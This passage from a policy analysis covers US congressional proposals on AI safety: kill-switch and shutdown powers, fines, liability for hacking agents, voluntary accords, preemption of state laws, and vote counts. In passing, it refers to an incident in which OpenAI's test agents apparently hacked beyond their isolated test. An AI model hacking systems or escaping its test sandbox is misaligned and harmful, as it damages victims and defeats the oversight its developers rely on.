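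Congress could make the fine more effective by setting the maximum at $20 million a day or twice the revenue the company earned from the model while disobeying the order, whichever was higher. No company, however large, could then profit from disobeying if it were fined the maximum.

It should also narrow the bill's exception for mistakes. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a misdirected report. But suppose Alder receives an order and, because of a software fault, its switch fails to stop a fifth of its servers. Alder could spend four weeks repairing the fault while the agents kept running on those servers, and then argue that it had never broken the law.

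## Getting a bill enacted

Neither main House bill had reached a floor vote by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster (a delaying tactic that lets a minority block a bill) or to override a veto by President Trump.

### Attempts before the elections

In July, the House Science Committee approved 11 bills that Obernolte and Trahan had drawn from their June discussion draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contained the safety rules for frontier models, was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the House could vote on a combined bill in December. By November, however, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act without his agreement.

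In September, two senators tried to pass a bill by *unanimous consent*. This shortcut avoids a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it by objecting.

Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made the first attempt on 16 September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Sen. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy turned down Paul's offer of a bipartisan study committee because it could cause further delay.

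Paul's question is a fair objection to an open-ended mandate but a much weaker one to the AI Kill Switch Act, because almost no doctor's practice or small software company would earn $500 million a year from a covered system.

Warner made the second attempt on 29 September with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) cites Warner's office as saying that Cruz objected. Cruz was negotiating a different AI bill with Klobuchar at the time, which may be why he blocked Warner's.

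The two objections don't show how a full vote would have gone, because one senator can block a bill under this procedure even if the other 99 support it. The Senate's main negotiations had also stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying on 29 September that he and Klobuchar had no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

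### After the elections

On 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. AI was a major issue in the campaign. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the poll combined AI with data centres, many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue agents. A September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, focused more directly on the technology. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

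House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair by acclamation on 18 November, while he was still pushing for a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before 3 January, Broadband Breakfast reports. That made him the fourth-ranking member of their leadership. Republicans decide which bills get a vote until January, when Democrats begin to set the House's agenda, so the new post should help him most from then.

Moran, the bill's Republican co-author, also became a co-chair of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, along with two Democrats, Beyer and Rep. George Whitesides of California, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members had joined by the end of the month. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to find out quickly what caused an incident, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. But a caucus is an informal group, so it can't issue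 subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

Democrats also disagreed about which committees should handle AI. Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee devoted to it. Cruz said taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders opposed a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Schumer had not taken a position on the joint committee.

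Three days later, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WPXI, that there was still no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. Lawmakers were discussing AI provisions for the year-end defence bill, but those Lau and colleagues describe would restrict AI chip exports, not create a shutdown power.

### What officials and companies want

Lieu calls his bill a "common sense idea", and the Alliance for Secure AI supports it. Trahan also supports a government shutdown power, but wants the Commerce Department to hold it. She said her bill would put AI safety "out in the open", rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

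President Trump rejects new rules for AI and considers the government's existing powers sufficient, although those powers have gaps. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, WLRN reports. Two days later he told reporters that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its lead over China. His point about China is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar pause, but a weaker one to an order that stops one dangerous model while other American models keep running.

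Thune prefers a limited federal law to leaving the companies alone. He called his draft with Klobuchar the "right approach", though he wasn't sure it would win support. Aides told Roll Call that it builds on a bill the two senators got through committee in the last Congress. Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants to go further, with strong federal standards and independent testing. Sen. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina who is retiring, rejected Trump's "hoax" description. He wanted the industry to design the rules first, after which Congress could write some of them into law.

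The AI companies say they want federal legislation, but they have not agreed on how much government control to accept. Anthropic's draft would let Commerce ask a judge to suspend a model. OpenAI says it supports federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but that description could fit most of the proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that NetChoice supported Obernolte and Trahan's June draft in general but objected to its audits.

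### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

The Trump administration's alternative to a new law is to ask companies to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June set up federal agency reviews of new frontier models. Developers can use these reviews to find problems before release, but taking part is voluntary.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they agreed to have internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

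Neither measure can force a company to report an incident, keep an agent's logs or shut down a model. The accord also does not bind companies that did not sign it. It might still have some indirect legal effect, because federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. A company that advertised its outside audits and then skipped them could face a claim from the Federal Trade Commission.

Companies have sometimes acted voluntarily. On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. These decisions are the best evidence for self-regulation, because both were probably costly. But Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Under a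 voluntary system, the same executives judge both the danger and the cost of delay.

Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to agree to slow AI development. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September and other AI leaders agreed, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegal coordination. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but Hawley opposes this because he doesn't want the companies "colluding any further", according to MeriTalk.

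### Making companies pay for the harm

Hawley and Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to use liability to make companies build safer agents. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to two groups:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.
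- **Developers** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The bill is meant to cover conduct that existing criminal law can miss. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He thought state injury law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support some civil cases. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care.

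The Hawley–Murphy bill fits the Hugging Face incident better than the AI Kill Switch Act does. OpenAI built and ran the agents and was testing their ability to hack, so it could hardly claim not to have known about that ability. A court would mainly have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards for isolating the test were reasonable. MeriTalk's summary of the bill mentions no exemption for tests.

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, but only if victims can trace the harm to that company. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion hack from 3% to 1%. It prevents an average of $20 million in damage, so it is worth buying. But if victims could identify the responsible company in only 40% of cases, the safeguard would reduce the company's expected liability by only $8 million, which is less than it costs.

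Better records would therefore make liability more effective. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' written reasoning so that investigators can track what the agents did, Roll Call reports. The Hawley–Murphy bill, as MeriTalk describes it, does not require this, so a company that feared lawsuits might choose to record less.

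A damages award also comes too late to prevent the harm, and the largest disasters could cost more than any company could pay. The bill partly addresses the timing problem by letting the US Attorney General and state attorneys general ask a court to block operators and developers that commit or attempt a hacking offence. A judge might then order a company to stop its agents, much as under Anthropic's draft, though only in hacking cases. State officials could sue even if a federal department refused to act.

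Hawley supports safety rules as well as liability, since he is a sponsor of the bill that would have the Energy Department test AI models.

### What happens to state laws

Congress has to decide whether a federal AI law should *preempt*, or replace, state AI laws. A federal *ceiling* prevents states from imposing stricter rules, while a federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets them go further.

Previous attempts to restrict state AI laws failed in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. House leaders then considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*), but that effort also failed.

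Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can’t block states", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

Pressure from the administration may still affect state AI laws even without formal preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

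The technology industry wants one national standard. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. It is therefore weak evidence about a law that covers a handful of frontier developers. The industry has a stronger argument that companies can have trouble complying with many states' different definitions and deadlines.

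Opponents of a ceiling argue that Congress is too slow to be the only regulator. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was criticising a three-year preemption provision that he attributed to the FRONTIER Act. Press accounts disagree on whether the three-year limit is still in the Act or was only in the June draft.

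The sponsors' proposals treat state law in different ways:

- **The FRONTIER Act as introduced** would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep general laws, protections for minors, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI.
- **Trahan's November revision** would create a floor. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive, but weaker ones would give way.
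- **The SAFE AI Act** is still an outline, so its effect on state law will depend on legal text that its authors have not published.

The FRONTIER Act's effect on existing state laws depends on what "new" means. If it means obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes, existing state laws would survive but states couldn't strengthen them. If it means any obligation beyond the federal ones, the Act would override existing laws too. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which suggests the sponsors wanted federal rules to replace them.

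The table applies the broader reading to the Act as introduced.

| State measure | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's revision |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Replaced by the federal 72 hours | Also replaced, because it is weaker |
| New York's 72-hour deadline | Replaced | Makes little difference, because the federal deadline is the same |
| Illinois's frontier safety law | Replaced where it covers risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Stricter parts survive |
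| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Probably survives, since it isn't mainly about risk | Probably survives |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on certifying evaluators and registering auditors | Probably survive where the duties fall on auditors, not developers | Probably survive |

If the SAFE AI Act's final text did not mention state law, all of these measures would probably survive. Under ordinary preemption rules, federal law overrides a state law when a company can't obey both or when the state law obstructs the federal one. A developer can meet both a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline by reporting within 72 hours.

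A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal law in some ways and weaker in others. Suppose a state gives companies 15 days to file a report, longer than the FRONTIER Act allows, but requires them to report near misses, which the Act does not. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they would have to decide whether the broader duty makes up for the longer deadline. Comparing each provision separately would be simpler, since the state would keep its near-miss rule and lose its deadline. But companies would then have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules, which the industry wants to avoid.

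If Congress barred stricter state rules only in the FRONTIER Act's three areas of transparency, audits and reporting, a state might be able to adopt a shutdown power like the one California's administration recommended in November, because an emergency order falls outside those areas. A company could still argue in court that two governments shouldn't give conflicting orders about the same model.

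Lieu accepts preemption in principle, but only if Congress first sets a reasonable national standard. He said that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). He has since said that he would reject a federal ceiling.

### Counting the votes

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate and then a simple majority to pass. The table compares the 60-vote threshold with the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. It assumes that every seat is filled, everyone votes and all Democrats support the bill.

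| Step in the next Congress | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

House Democrats could pass a bill even if 41 of them voted against it. In the Senate, each Democratic vote against a bill would have to be offset by another Republican vote for it. The House count leaves out three seats, and if Democrats won all three, they would need 28 Republican votes to override a veto instead of 31.

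A recent bill on electricity costs from data centres shows how much the Senate's 60-vote rule matters. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House 417–3 but failed to advance in the Senate on a 57–43 vote.

Four Republican votes for some kind of AI safety law seem possible. Hawley has sponsored two AI bills with Democrats, Kennedy wants a kill switch that companies control, and Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress. But senators who support one safety measure won't necessarily support another. Kennedy, for example, might not accept a switch that the government could order companies to use.

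Overriding a veto would be far harder, because it would require votes from a quarter of Senate Republicans and about 18% of House Republicans. In September, Roll Call reported that even the bipartisan safety bills lacked the support to reach the floor.

Lieu's bill would need more Republican votes in the Senate during the lame-duck session because Republicans still hold 53 seats. Even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported it, 13 Republicans would have to vote to end a filibuster. Johnson would also have to allow a House vote.

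Time is short as well. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither and Congress has adjourned by then, the bill dies and Congress can't override him. Trump could therefore stop any bill that reached him after 22 December by leaving it unsigned until this Congress ended.

Preemption makes it harder to assemble a majority. A federal ceiling, which would override stricter state laws, could attract Republicans and perhaps Trump, whose March framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". But it would lose Lieu and other Democrats who want to keep those laws. Trahan's floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would suit those Democrats better, but Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of November.

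Supporters could try to attach a shutdown power to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Trump would then have to accept the power or veto the whole bill. He vetoed the 2020 defence bill that December, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, two days before its term ended. But the members who voted to override had many reasons to protect the bill, and congressional leaders could remove an AI provision if they thought it put the defence bill at risk.
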